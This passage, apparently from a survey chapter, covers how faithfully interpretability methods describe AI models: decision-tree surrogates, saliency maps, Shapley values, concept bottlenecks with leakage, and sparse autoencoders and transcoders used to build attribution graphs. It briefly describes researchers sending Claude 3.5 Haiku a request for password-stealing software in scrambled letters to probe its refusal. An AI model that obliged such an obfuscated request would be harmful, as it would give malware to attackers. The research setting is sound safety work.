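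A person can still follow a single decision, which takes at most 15 questions, but nobody can take in 1,800 questions as a description of the agent. Farooq and Iqbal leave the full trees for software to check and suggest that human auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. These extracts are short enough to read because they omit nearly all of the policy.

The remaining 2.1% disagreement also limits what checking the tree can establish about the network. Farooq and Iqbal prove that if the tree leads to a bad event with probability p, the network does so with probability at most p + Hε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and ε = 0.021, Hε is 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound doesn't restrict the network's probability of a bad event.

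They therefore ran the networks themselves in simulation. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, close to the 0.3% predicted from the trees. The drones captured all their targets in 48.2% of episodes, against a prediction of 43.8%. The trees were therefore a better guide to safety than to success, which the researchers traced to where the trees and networks disagreed. Of these disagreements, 68% were in crowded areas, where communication is most complex, and only 7% were in states close to a collision.

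High fidelity also depended on the features available to the tree. Trees of the same depth that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2% fidelity. The rest of the gain came from features that the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, which the trees tested most often. Testing this distance makes the tree easier to read, but it doesn't show that the network computes it.

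Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to put a price on complexity. They applied the information bottleneck from the previous section to the explanation instead of the agent. Their method searches for the tree Φ that maximises

I(Φ; Y) − λI(Φ; X),

where X is the input and Y is the agent's estimate of how much better or worse each action is than its average prospects. A larger λ favours a simpler tree. In practice, the method adds up the cost of writing down the tree and the cost of its remaining errors. A further question earns its place only if it reduces the errors by more than λ times the cost of describing it.

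The method converts each image into a short list of object features, such as the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar in the game Flappy Bird. It then searches over whole trees instead of choosing each question separately. For Flappy Bird, it found a tree with 62 leaves, or end points, that fitted the agent's estimates about as well as a standard tree with 1,007 leaves built directly from the pixels. Part of the reduction in size came from the features, since a standard tree that used the same features had only 204 leaves and fitted slightly less well.

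Another method copied the agent more closely than the smallest tree did, scoring about 12% higher on the same measure of fit, but its tree had 1,144 leaves. The researchers' choice of λ determines whether that improvement justifies more than a thousand extra leaves. The formula also penalizes information loss by its amount, whether or not the lost information matters for safety.

### Explaining one decision at a time

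A *local explanation* covers a single decision instead of the whole policy. One example is a *saliency map*, the type of heat map that earlier examples used for Pong. To make one, software blurs or alters a small area of the screen, runs the network again, measures how much its output changes, and repeats this across the screen. The map keeps the location and size of each area's influence on that decision, but it loses the direction of the influence, how areas work together, and what would happen in any other frame.

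People often fill these gaps with a story about the agent's strategy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) tested such stories. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, saliency maps sometimes highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, and observers had inferred that the agent was aiming for the tunnel. The researchers changed the state of the game directly, for instance by mirroring the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side. If the agent was aiming for the tunnel, the highlighting should have moved with it, but it did not reliably do so. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but that experiments like these are needed to test them.

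*Shapley values*, an idea from game theory, divide the credit for a decision among the agent's inputs. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|!(n − |C| − 1)!/n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set C of the other inputs, and v(C) is the agent's expected output when only the inputs in C are known. In effect, the formula reveals the inputs in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when input i appears. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for calculating these values.

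The result depends on how v fills in the unknown inputs. Suppose a Pong agent moves to the height of the opponent's paddle and ignores the ball. The ball and the opponent are always level, their average height is 0, and both are now at height 1. Qian and Zhao use a version of v that fills in unknown inputs with values that normally accompany the known ones. Knowing the ball's height then reveals the opponent's, so v is 0 when nothing is known and 1 when at least one height is known. The ball's credit is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, even though the agent ignores the ball.

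Another version draws the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. Knowing only the ball's height then leaves the expected output at 0, so the ball gets no credit and the opponent gets all of it. This matches the mechanism, but only because the calculation includes positions of the ball and the opponent that never occur together in the game. Both versions apply the formula correctly, and a chart of the results doesn't show which one was used.

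### When a local explanation is informative

People usually want a local explanation to tell them something about other cases, such as what the agent would do if the ball were slightly higher. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) examine when such inferences are justified in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They represent what the user already knows as a set of functions that the model might be. Seeing the model's output for one input rules out every function that gives a different output for that input, and seeing the explanation also rules out every function that would have received a different explanation.

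They call the explanation *informative* if this second step rules out some behaviour on other inputs. More exactly, the user could list every combination of outputs that the remaining functions could produce on a random sample of n inputs. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, seeing it shortens this list. Ruling out a function may not shorten the list, because another function that gives the same outputs on the sample may remain.

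Suppose the delivery robot computes a score from a continuous battery reading and recharges when the score is above zero. At a reading of 5, the score is −0.2, and the explanation gives its gradient, a drop of 0.2 for each extra unit of charge. If the user knows that the score is a straight line, they can work out the whole rule from the score and the gradient. The score is zero at 4, so the robot recharges below 4.

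If the score may also have tiny wiggles, we can't infer anything about other readings from the gradient. For any behaviour that was possible before we knew the gradient, some function behaves the same way at all the sampled readings but bends sharply very close to 5 to match the gradient there. The proofs for other explanations similarly construct a sufficiently flexible function that satisfies the explanation without changing its outputs on the sample.

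| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and in how fast it can change |
| Shapley values (inputs drawn independently) | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor: a rule under which a stated share of cases get the same result | A decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
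| Counterfactual: a case with a different result | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer case has a different result |

The exceptions in the last two rows work because they describe a whole region. For example, if a counterfactual is the nearest case with a different result, every closer case must have the same result as the original. In practice, software searches for a nearby counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest, so users rarely get this benefit. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results in the table still hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors do not overlap.

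These theorems apply to data in tables, where each input is a short list of numbers, and not to language models. In most cases they assume that every region of possible inputs has some chance of occurring. They also address only what a user can rule out with certainty. A real network may well be smoother than the strangest function that fits the evidence, and an engineer looking for bugs can reasonably assume that it is. Someone who has to justify a decision in court or certify a machine may need certainty, and Günther and colleagues suggest supplying information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation.

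An explanation can also be "informative" in this sense but have no practical use, because it only has to rule out one combination of outputs. For trees with a depth limit of K, the proof for Shapley values uses samples of more than 2^K inputs, or more than 32,768 at a depth of 15.

The definition also covers only inputs that can occur, which matters in a case like Pong. Günther and colleagues consider two inputs that are always equal, as the heights of the ball and the opponent nearly are, and a model that is constant within each cell of a grid and averages zero. Shapley values computed by drawing the inputs independently are then completely uninformative by this definition, because any behaviour in ordinary play is compatible with them. But they do carry information about what the model would do if the ball and the opponent were at different heights, which an interpreter needs to find out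 which of the two the agent follows.

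## Do agents built to be readable avoid the loss?

A simplified copy of an agent is bound to be wrong somewhere, and its users generally can't tell where. Rudin argues for readable models because they avoid this problem. If a decision tree or a short list of rules makes the decisions, there is no second model that could differ from it.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. One example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

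Reading an agent's decision rules can reveal mistakes that don't show up in its score. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained a small decision tree to reach a goal in a grid world while avoiding lava. The agent solved the task consistently, but the tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural networks failed in the same way, but to find the flaw in a network, someone would have had to think of that test first. After the researchers retrained the tree on random layouts, it could solve them.

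### Training the tree itself

A network learns through many tiny adjustments, each in the direction that improves its results. Decision trees are hard to train this way because a tiny change to a threshold usually changes no decisions, so there is no indication of which direction is better. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* avoids this problem by training a network to choose the tree's tests.

Suppose the delivery robot learns by this method. Its network never receives the battery level, only a range that contains it, which starts as 0 to 9. The network can test whether the level is above 4, for example, which narrows the range but incurs a small penalty. Or it can choose a real action, after which the range resets.

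The network's choice can depend only on the answers so far, so its policy is equivalent to a decision tree. To write out the tree, a program gives the network the widest range, records the question it asks, follows both answers, and repeats this until every branch ends in an action. The tree matches the network exactly, so engineers can discard the network.

In a task about making items in the right order, trees trained this way were about four questions deep. Trees that VIPER fitted to an existing agent earned almost the same reward but were about six questions deep, because they also reproduced needless complications in that agent's behaviour.

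In a driving task with a maximum reward of 50, the decision tree's size and score depended on the learning algorithm. One algorithm produced trees about ten questions deep that scored 49.2. Another usually produced a tree with a single question, which a person could understand completely, but it scored only 45.4. That is hardly more than the 45 or so that an agent earns by always staying in the slow lane, which has no potholes.

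Marton and colleagues object that asking questions makes the learning problem harder than the original task, which limits the method to very simple tasks.

### Rules that add up

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, made the value function readable instead. For each action a, their agent adds up the weights of the rules that apply in state s:

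Q(s, a) = Σ βᵢ φᵢ(s),

where the sum runs over the rules for that action, φᵢ(s) is 1 if rule i's condition holds and 0 otherwise, and βᵢ is the rule's weight. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

With ten rules per action, the agent matched or came close to the best standard methods on six of seven small tasks. On the seventh, a taxi task, it averaged −21.5, compared with 10.6 for a plain table of values and 3.3 for a neural network. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score to the fixed number of rules, which could not capture a good strategy for a more complex task.

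Readers can also misunderstand the rules by taking them one at a time. In blackjack, one rule adds 0.349 to the estimated value of sticking (taking no more cards) when the player holds 20 or more. Another subtracts 0.538 from it when the dealer shows 9 or higher and the player holds 20 or less. The agent takes another card only if that action has a higher total value than sticking, and this comparison depends on every rule that applies to either action. The second rule only lowers the value of sticking, but Yang and colleagues read its negative weight as a suggestion that taking another card could be better, even with 20.

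### Turning a soft tree into a hard one

Another way to train a tree is to make it *soft*. At each question, a soft tree follows both branches and gives each a probability. The probability of one branch is

p = σ((w·x + b)/T),

where x is the list of inputs, w is the list of their weights, b is an offset, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The temperature T controls how decisive the question is, and a low temperature pushes p towards 0 or 1. Small changes to the weights now produce small changes in the output, so the tree can learn in the same way as a network.

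A soft tree is difficult to read because every branch contributes to every decision and every question mixes all the inputs. Engineers therefore often convert it into an ordinary, hard tree after training, which can change the policy.

One cause is that a hard tree follows a single branch. Suppose a soft tree for driving has a left branch with a probability of 0.4, which ends in "brake". The right branch, with a probability of 0.6, leads to a second split, where "steer left" has a probability of 0.55 and "steer right" 0.45. Overall, braking has a probability of 0.40, steering left 0.33 and steering right 0.27. The soft tree's most likely action is to brake, but a hard tree that takes the more likely branch each time steers left.

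The conversion also reduces each question to one input. The procedure in *CDT* (2020), a paper on tree-based agents, keeps the input with the largest weight and divides the offset by that weight to obtain a threshold. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to carry on when

b + 2n − 4.5 > 0,

where b is now its battery level and n is 1 if the charger is near and 0 if it is far. This is exactly the best rule. The largest weight belongs to n, so the hard version asks whether n is above 2.25. It never is, so the robot always recharges and never delivers anything. If the engineers had recorded the battery as a fraction of its highest level, its weight would have been 9 instead of 1. The hard robot would then have recharged below level 5, which is wrong in only two of the 20 states.

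Marton and colleagues measured the damage on standard control tasks, where higher scores are better.

| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | The soft tree made hard | Hard tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −72 | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −124 | −221 | −57 |

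The last column shows the paper's own method, SYMPOL, which trains a tree that makes every decision with yes-or-no questions. It treats the rounding step as smooth only when calculating how to adjust the tree. People therefore read the same tree that training produced, which had about 50 nodes on average after pruning. On the landing task, this directly trained tree still scored far below the network, so the method doesn't remove the performance lost by using a tree.

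*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a paper on planning bridge maintenance, makes a different compromise. It uses a soft tree with a temperature of about 0.01, which makes the tree almost hard, and then "freezes" it. The frozen tree keeps the weighted sums, which avoids the robot's problem, but its questions are harder to read because they still combine several inputs.

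### Units that carry more than their label

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept, such as "the battery is low", and the rest of the network decides using only those units. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, note that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards useful information that the named concepts don't cover. Training can recover some of that accuracy through *concept leakage*, in which the units also encode the missing information.

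Suppose the delivery robot has one unit, labelled "battery below 5", and recharges when the unit's value is above 0.75. After training, the unit behaves as follows.

| Situation | Unit's value | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|
| Battery at 3 or 4, charger near | 0.6 | Carries on |
| Any other state with the battery below 5 | 0.9 | Recharges |
| Battery at 5 or above | 0.1 | Carries on |

Rounding the unit's value to 0 or 1 gives the correct label in all 20 states, and the robot makes the best choice in all 20. But at levels 3 and 4 the robot's choice depends on the distance to the charger, which doesn't appear in the label. An engineer who checked only the unit's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

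Mutual information can measure the leak. If K is the unit's value, D the distance and C the true label, the leak is I(K; D | C), the information K gives about D to someone who already knows C. Here it is about 0.24 bits when the battery is below 5 and zero otherwise, or about 0.12 bits on average.

Another test is to replace the unit's value with the true label, 0 or 1, and check whether decisions change. The robot then recharges at every level below 5 and makes the best choice in only 18 states, two fewer than before, which shows that it was using more than the label. Allowing the unit only two values would prevent the leak but also lose those two correct decisions.

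*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) gives the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. A calculation of the unit's effect on the output would be correct, but a reader would attribute the whole effect to sports.

Their remedy is to train the model with the true labels in place of its own values, so that the units can't carry anything else. They do this at every step at first and less often later, so that the model learns to work with its own values. Leakage becomes possible again as the true labels become less frequent. Other designs add a side channel for unlabelled information, which Gao and colleagues describe as giving up part of the match between explanation and computation in exchange for capability.

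### Readable only in name

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) argues that no type of model is inherently readable. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could work through all of it in a reasonable time. By that standard, a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a small neural network. The drone-steering trees from the previous section, with about 1,800 questions each, would fail it even if they had been the original agents.

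A looser standard is that every input, number and step should have an intuitive explanation. This excludes simple rules that use obscure inputs, such as "recharge if feature 17 is above 0.3". The weight on a familiar input can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model predicts the risk of flu, and the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who can see all the arithmetic could still read a positive weight as the effect of vaccination and conclude that vaccines cause flu.

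### A language model built around concepts

Madsen and colleagues built a concept bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They first used other language models to tag millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the training text with them.

As Steerling-8B processes text, an ordinary network produces an activation h at each position. A concept module then splits this into three parts, h = k + u + ε, and the model's score for each possible word y is

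score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y,

where k is the contribution of the labelled concepts, u is the contribution of concepts that the model learned without labels, ε is the remainder, and W_y is the model's list of weights for that word. Since the score is a plain sum, anyone can calculate how much each concept added to it.

This split is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so it would be just as exact if the remainder made up the whole score. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained the model to keep the remainder small, and measured the share of the score that came from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. The share was 87.6%, but this includes the unlabelled concepts. For example, if named concepts contributed 2, unlabelled concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the share would be 8/9, or 89%, although the named concepts supplied only 22%.

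They also asked a language model to rate how well each labelled concept's name matches the words the concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. In a separate study, people rated the library's names for sets of related words at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. These ratings suggest that the names are meaningful, but they don't rule out leakage, since a unit can promote the right words and still carry something else. Their other two measures don't test directly for leakage either. One checks whether the units detect their concepts, which the robot's leaky unit did perfectly, and the other checks whether the labelled and unlabelled parts overlap.

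### What readability costs a language model

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size. Those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Because the models also differed in design and computing power, this comparison doesn't show how much making a model readable lowers its performance.

Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that readability carries a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. One reason to expect this is that the module's share of the parameters shrinks with scale, from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B.

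But the fitted curves are too uncertain to settle the matter. For models of Steerling's type, they imply that prediction error would eventually fall to 1.94 with the module and 2.66 without it, which would mean that readability improves performance. The 90% interval for the 1.94 figure runs from about 0.14 to 2.47. Madsen and colleagues themselves suspect that the curves with the module are too steep, because the large concept library handicaps the smallest models.

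### Does post hoc interpretation offer any guarantee?

Madsen and colleagues argue that post hoc methods can succeed but offer no guarantee, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions. It doesn't ensure that the model's internal parts match human concepts or that testing the model with information missing gives meaningful results. For example, an analyst may measure how much a word matters by replacing it with a blank and seeing how the output changes. If the model wasn't trained on blanks, the change may be a reaction to the unfamiliar blank rather than to the loss of the word. Two models can also perform equally well while working differently inside, so even a faithful explanation describes only the model that training happened to produce.

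Steerling-8B learned by filling in blanks, so a blank is a familiar input. But its scores for input words come from Integrated Gradients, a method developed for ordinary networks. It adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the blank to the real word. Training included both ends of this path, but not the mixtures of blank and word in between.

The concept scores have a clearer guarantee, but they cover only the last step. They can show that "sports" raised a word's score, but not why the model treated "sports" as relevant, because an ordinary network with billions of parameters computed that relevance. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. The model has the weakness Lipton identified in simple rules over obscure inputs, and explaining the rest of the network would still require post hoc methods.

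Agents already in use also need methods for interpreting a model after training. Lipton points out that people can interpret an opaque model this way without sacrificing its performance. Replacing an opaque agent with a readable one would not explain what the old agent did, and the new one would make its own mistakes. Madsen and colleagues designed their method for training a model from scratch and expect weaker guarantees from applying it to an existing model.

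Building an agent to be readable ensures that its explanation matches how it decides, but only for the part people can read, and only if the agent isn't converted into another form after training. A small decision tree trained directly on meaningful inputs meets these conditions for its whole policy. Whatever the tree can't express results in lower reward, which is easy to measure. In a concept bottleneck model, the concept labels can differ from what the network that activates them actually detects. This mismatch is harder to notice because the calculation from concepts to action is still correct.

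## What is lost when a network's activations are rewritten as readable features?

Most networks have no layer of named concepts like Steerling-8B's, so anyone explaining their decisions in terms of concepts has to look for those concepts in the activations. The usual method is to train a second network that rewrites the activations as *features*, patterns that often match something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. The second network is a surrogate, like the decision trees fitted to agents, but it imitates the inside of the original network as well as its outputs.

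### Why researchers stopped reading neurons

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers usually has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) then processes each position separately. The MLP's internal units are called *neurons*, and each produces one number.

Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

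Suppose the delivery robot's network has a layer of two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It could represent "battery low" as (1, 0), "charger far" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "carrying a parcel" as (−0.5, −0.87). When only one concept is present, the pair of numbers identifies it. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its value alone is hard to interpret. If all three are present equally, they add up to (0, 0), which is the same activation as when none is present.

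### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* takes an activation apart into features and puts it back together. From an activation h, it computes a long list of feature strengths a, nearly all of them zero. It then builds an approximation ĥ by adding up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aⱼ,

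where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second adds up the feature strengths, and λ sets the price of using features. A higher price gives shorter descriptions with larger errors.

The sparsity penalty also distorts the features. For a feature of true strength s that does not overlap with any other, the autoencoder assigns the strength a that minimises (s − a)² + λa, which is a = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 disappears. A weak feature can still matter in a close decision, such as the delivery robot's choice between estimates of 6.1 and 6.0.

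A feature may also not cover every case its label suggests. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe *feature absorption*, in which specific features take over cases from a general one. This can leave, for example, a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. An analyst who labelled it "US cities" would overlook that it excludes the two largest. They also collected twelve prompts that a model completed with the word "during", and found no single feature active on all of them.

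A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computes the next one. A *transcoder* imitates a step of that computation by taking the same input as an MLP and learning to reproduce the MLP's output y. It is trained to minimise ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the transcoder's output, plus a penalty for using many features. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed using transcoders to find circuits.

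Ameisen and colleagues developed this into a method based on *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖Wᵢ‖aᵢ),

where ℓ runs over the layers and i over all the features, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the overall size of feature i's outgoing weights, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so for large c the second term roughly counts the active features.

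### Building a replacement model

A *replacement model* uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP's output. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7%.

For a smaller, 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%, and the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because it used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement model that so often chooses a different token is a poor basis for explaining the original.

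Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record how its attention moved information between positions, and hold that pattern fixed. They also measure the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's, and add it back as an error term. The local replacement model then gives the same output as the original on that prompt, no matter how large the error term is. The remainder in Steerling-8B has the same effect.

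An *attribution graph* shows how the local replacement model reaches its output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The arrow from one feature to another has a weight equal to the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection between them. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to "Texas". If an error term contributes another 0.4, the total is 1.6, and a quarter of the input to "Texas" is unexplained.

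A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which together with the remaining arrows explain about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw a diagram of the groups.

### What the graph leaves out

An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so the explanation stops there. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

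Other losses don't show up as errors. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that it mattered that "Sally" had followed "Aunt", because that match happens in the attention pattern, which the method treats as given. By default, the graph also shows only active features. If a model invents an answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" features, the graph omits those features.

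The local replacement model can also respond differently from the original to an internal change, even though the two agree on the prompt itself. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction), and the differences then grew from layer to layer. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test on the original model.

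### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify Texas as the state and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. The attribution graph contained both a two-step path through "Texas" features and a more direct path.

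The researchers then suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model. The "Texas" features weakened, features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so this is good evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step.

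The method gives weaker evidence for the details of the graph because it holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues add that they usually change whole groups of features at once and use the layer where the effect is greatest, which tests the graph only coarsely.

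Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Matching the activations and matching the output

Researchers judge a replacement by how well it reproduces the activations or by how well it preserves the final output. The *fraction of variance unexplained* measures the activations:

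FVU = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²,

where y is the true output of the part being replaced, ŷ is the replacement's version, and ȳ is the average of y. A perfect replacement scores 0, and one that always gives the average scores 1.

*Output divergence* compares the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to each possible output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

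KL = Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/Q(w)],

where P(w) is the original's probability for output w and Q(w) is the altered model's. It is zero when the probabilities are identical.

Suppose a layer in the delivery robot's network produces two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the brightness of the floor, and has no effect on the robot's choice. The second is either 1, which makes the probability of recharging 90%, or −1, which makes it 10%. If the second number were 0, the probability would be 50%. All four combinations are equally common, so the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1.

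| Replacement | Variance unexplained | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first number, sets the second to 0 | 1/101, or 1% | 0.53 bits |
| Keeps the second number, sets the first to 0 | 100/101, or 99% | 0 |

One replacement for a robot's network activations explains 99% of their variance but loses everything the robot uses to decide. Another preserves every decision but reconstructs the activations so poorly that anyone who checked only the reconstruction would think it useless.

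In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported a similar disagreement in real language models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and set the rest to zero. On its own, this reconstructed the output worse than always predicting the average. After they trained a linear correction to apply to the result, the neurons had lower output divergence than transcoders but still left much more variance unexplained.

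Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. However, they trained the correction partly to reduce output divergence, whereas a standard transcoder is trained only to reconstruct, and this difference may account for some of the neurons' advantage.

A separate test supports this conclusion. It measured how closely the transcoder's response to small input changes matched the MLP's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, the transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that closely matched single neurons also scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together scored only 0.05.

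But transcoders captured some specific concepts that neurons did not. The researchers picked the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The transcoder's feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron did in almost none. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts as separate features.

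### High agreement in an agent's memory

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders to study agents that keep notes between conversations. Such an agent writes down facts about the user, manages its notes by adding, updating or deleting them, and reads them to answer questions. In one failure, an agent running on a 0.6-billion-parameter model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking.

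For each stage, the researchers found the ten features that appeared most consistently in their graphs, set them to zero, and compared the effect with zeroing random features in the same layers. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, zeroing the managing features changed the probability of the model's choice by 0.26 more than zeroing random ones. For writing and reading, the difference was close to zero. In a 4-billion-parameter model, zeroing the features had clear effects for all three stages. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can decide what to do with a memory before they can reliably handle its content.

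Alternatively, the small model's transcoders may have been poor and missed the features for content. Mao and colleagues say they can rule this out because the replacement model chose the same top token as the original on 148 of 150 prompts (98.7%), but this is weaker evidence than it seems.

The test checked one token per prompt, right after a fixed opening that limits what can come next. When managing its notes, for example, the model has only four valid choices. Mao and colleagues don't say whether the replacement kept its error terms in this test. If it did, close agreement would be automatic.

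A replacement can produce the right token without its features showing how the model found it. Transcoders imitate only the MLPs, so if attention copies a fact from the conversation, the answer can be right even though no feature copied it. When Mao and colleagues zeroed the small model's main writing and reading features, it still recalled 53.6% of facts, compared with 54.0% normally, so its recall hardly depended on those features. They acknowledge that they did not trace attention, and that "no detectable signal" refers only to the MLPs.

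An incomplete account can still help with debugging. When an agent running on an 8-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers, the researchers zeroed the features for each stage in turn and attributed the failure to the stage where this had the largest effect. This method identified the faulty stage in 76.2% of 193 failures, while a language model that read the agent's full record identified it in 73.1%.

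### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a formal test of whether an autoencoder preserves a model's predictions. They replace the activation at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run. They then prove that

R(M) ≤ R(S) + ε + Δη.

R(M) is the original model's average prediction loss, in bits. R(S) is the loss when the model uses the reconstruction, restricted to features that appeared in a calibration sample. ε is the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction, η is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full certificate adds terms for sampling error, which shrink as the test set grows.

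The certificate passes if the total is lower than the loss from guessing tokens uniformly at random, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. With unlimited test data, the total would be about 7.2 bits at layer 30 of that model. At layer 4 it would be 26.3 bits, so the certificate could not pass with any amount of data. Reconstructions at early layers were less accurate, and later layers amplified the errors. GPT-2 Small, an older model, showed much less difference between layers.

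A reconstruction can pass without closely matching the original model's predictions. Layer 20 passes with a total of 12.5 bits, although the model using the reconstruction picks the same top token as the original only 36% of the time. Agreement is 67% at layer 30 and 0.8% at layer 4. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also stress that the certificate covers only predictive loss. It does not guarantee that the features mean what their labels suggest, or that the model uses them.

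### When the match breaks down

Certificates and agreement scores apply to the kind of text used in the test and may not hold for other kinds. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues trained small language models on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or clustering them. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar kinds of input but less well on new ones. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled, and sometimes it did better than the original.

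Transcoders carry the same risk. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the original's. They suggest the scrambled request for password-stealing software may have produced so many error nodes because it was unlike ordinary text.

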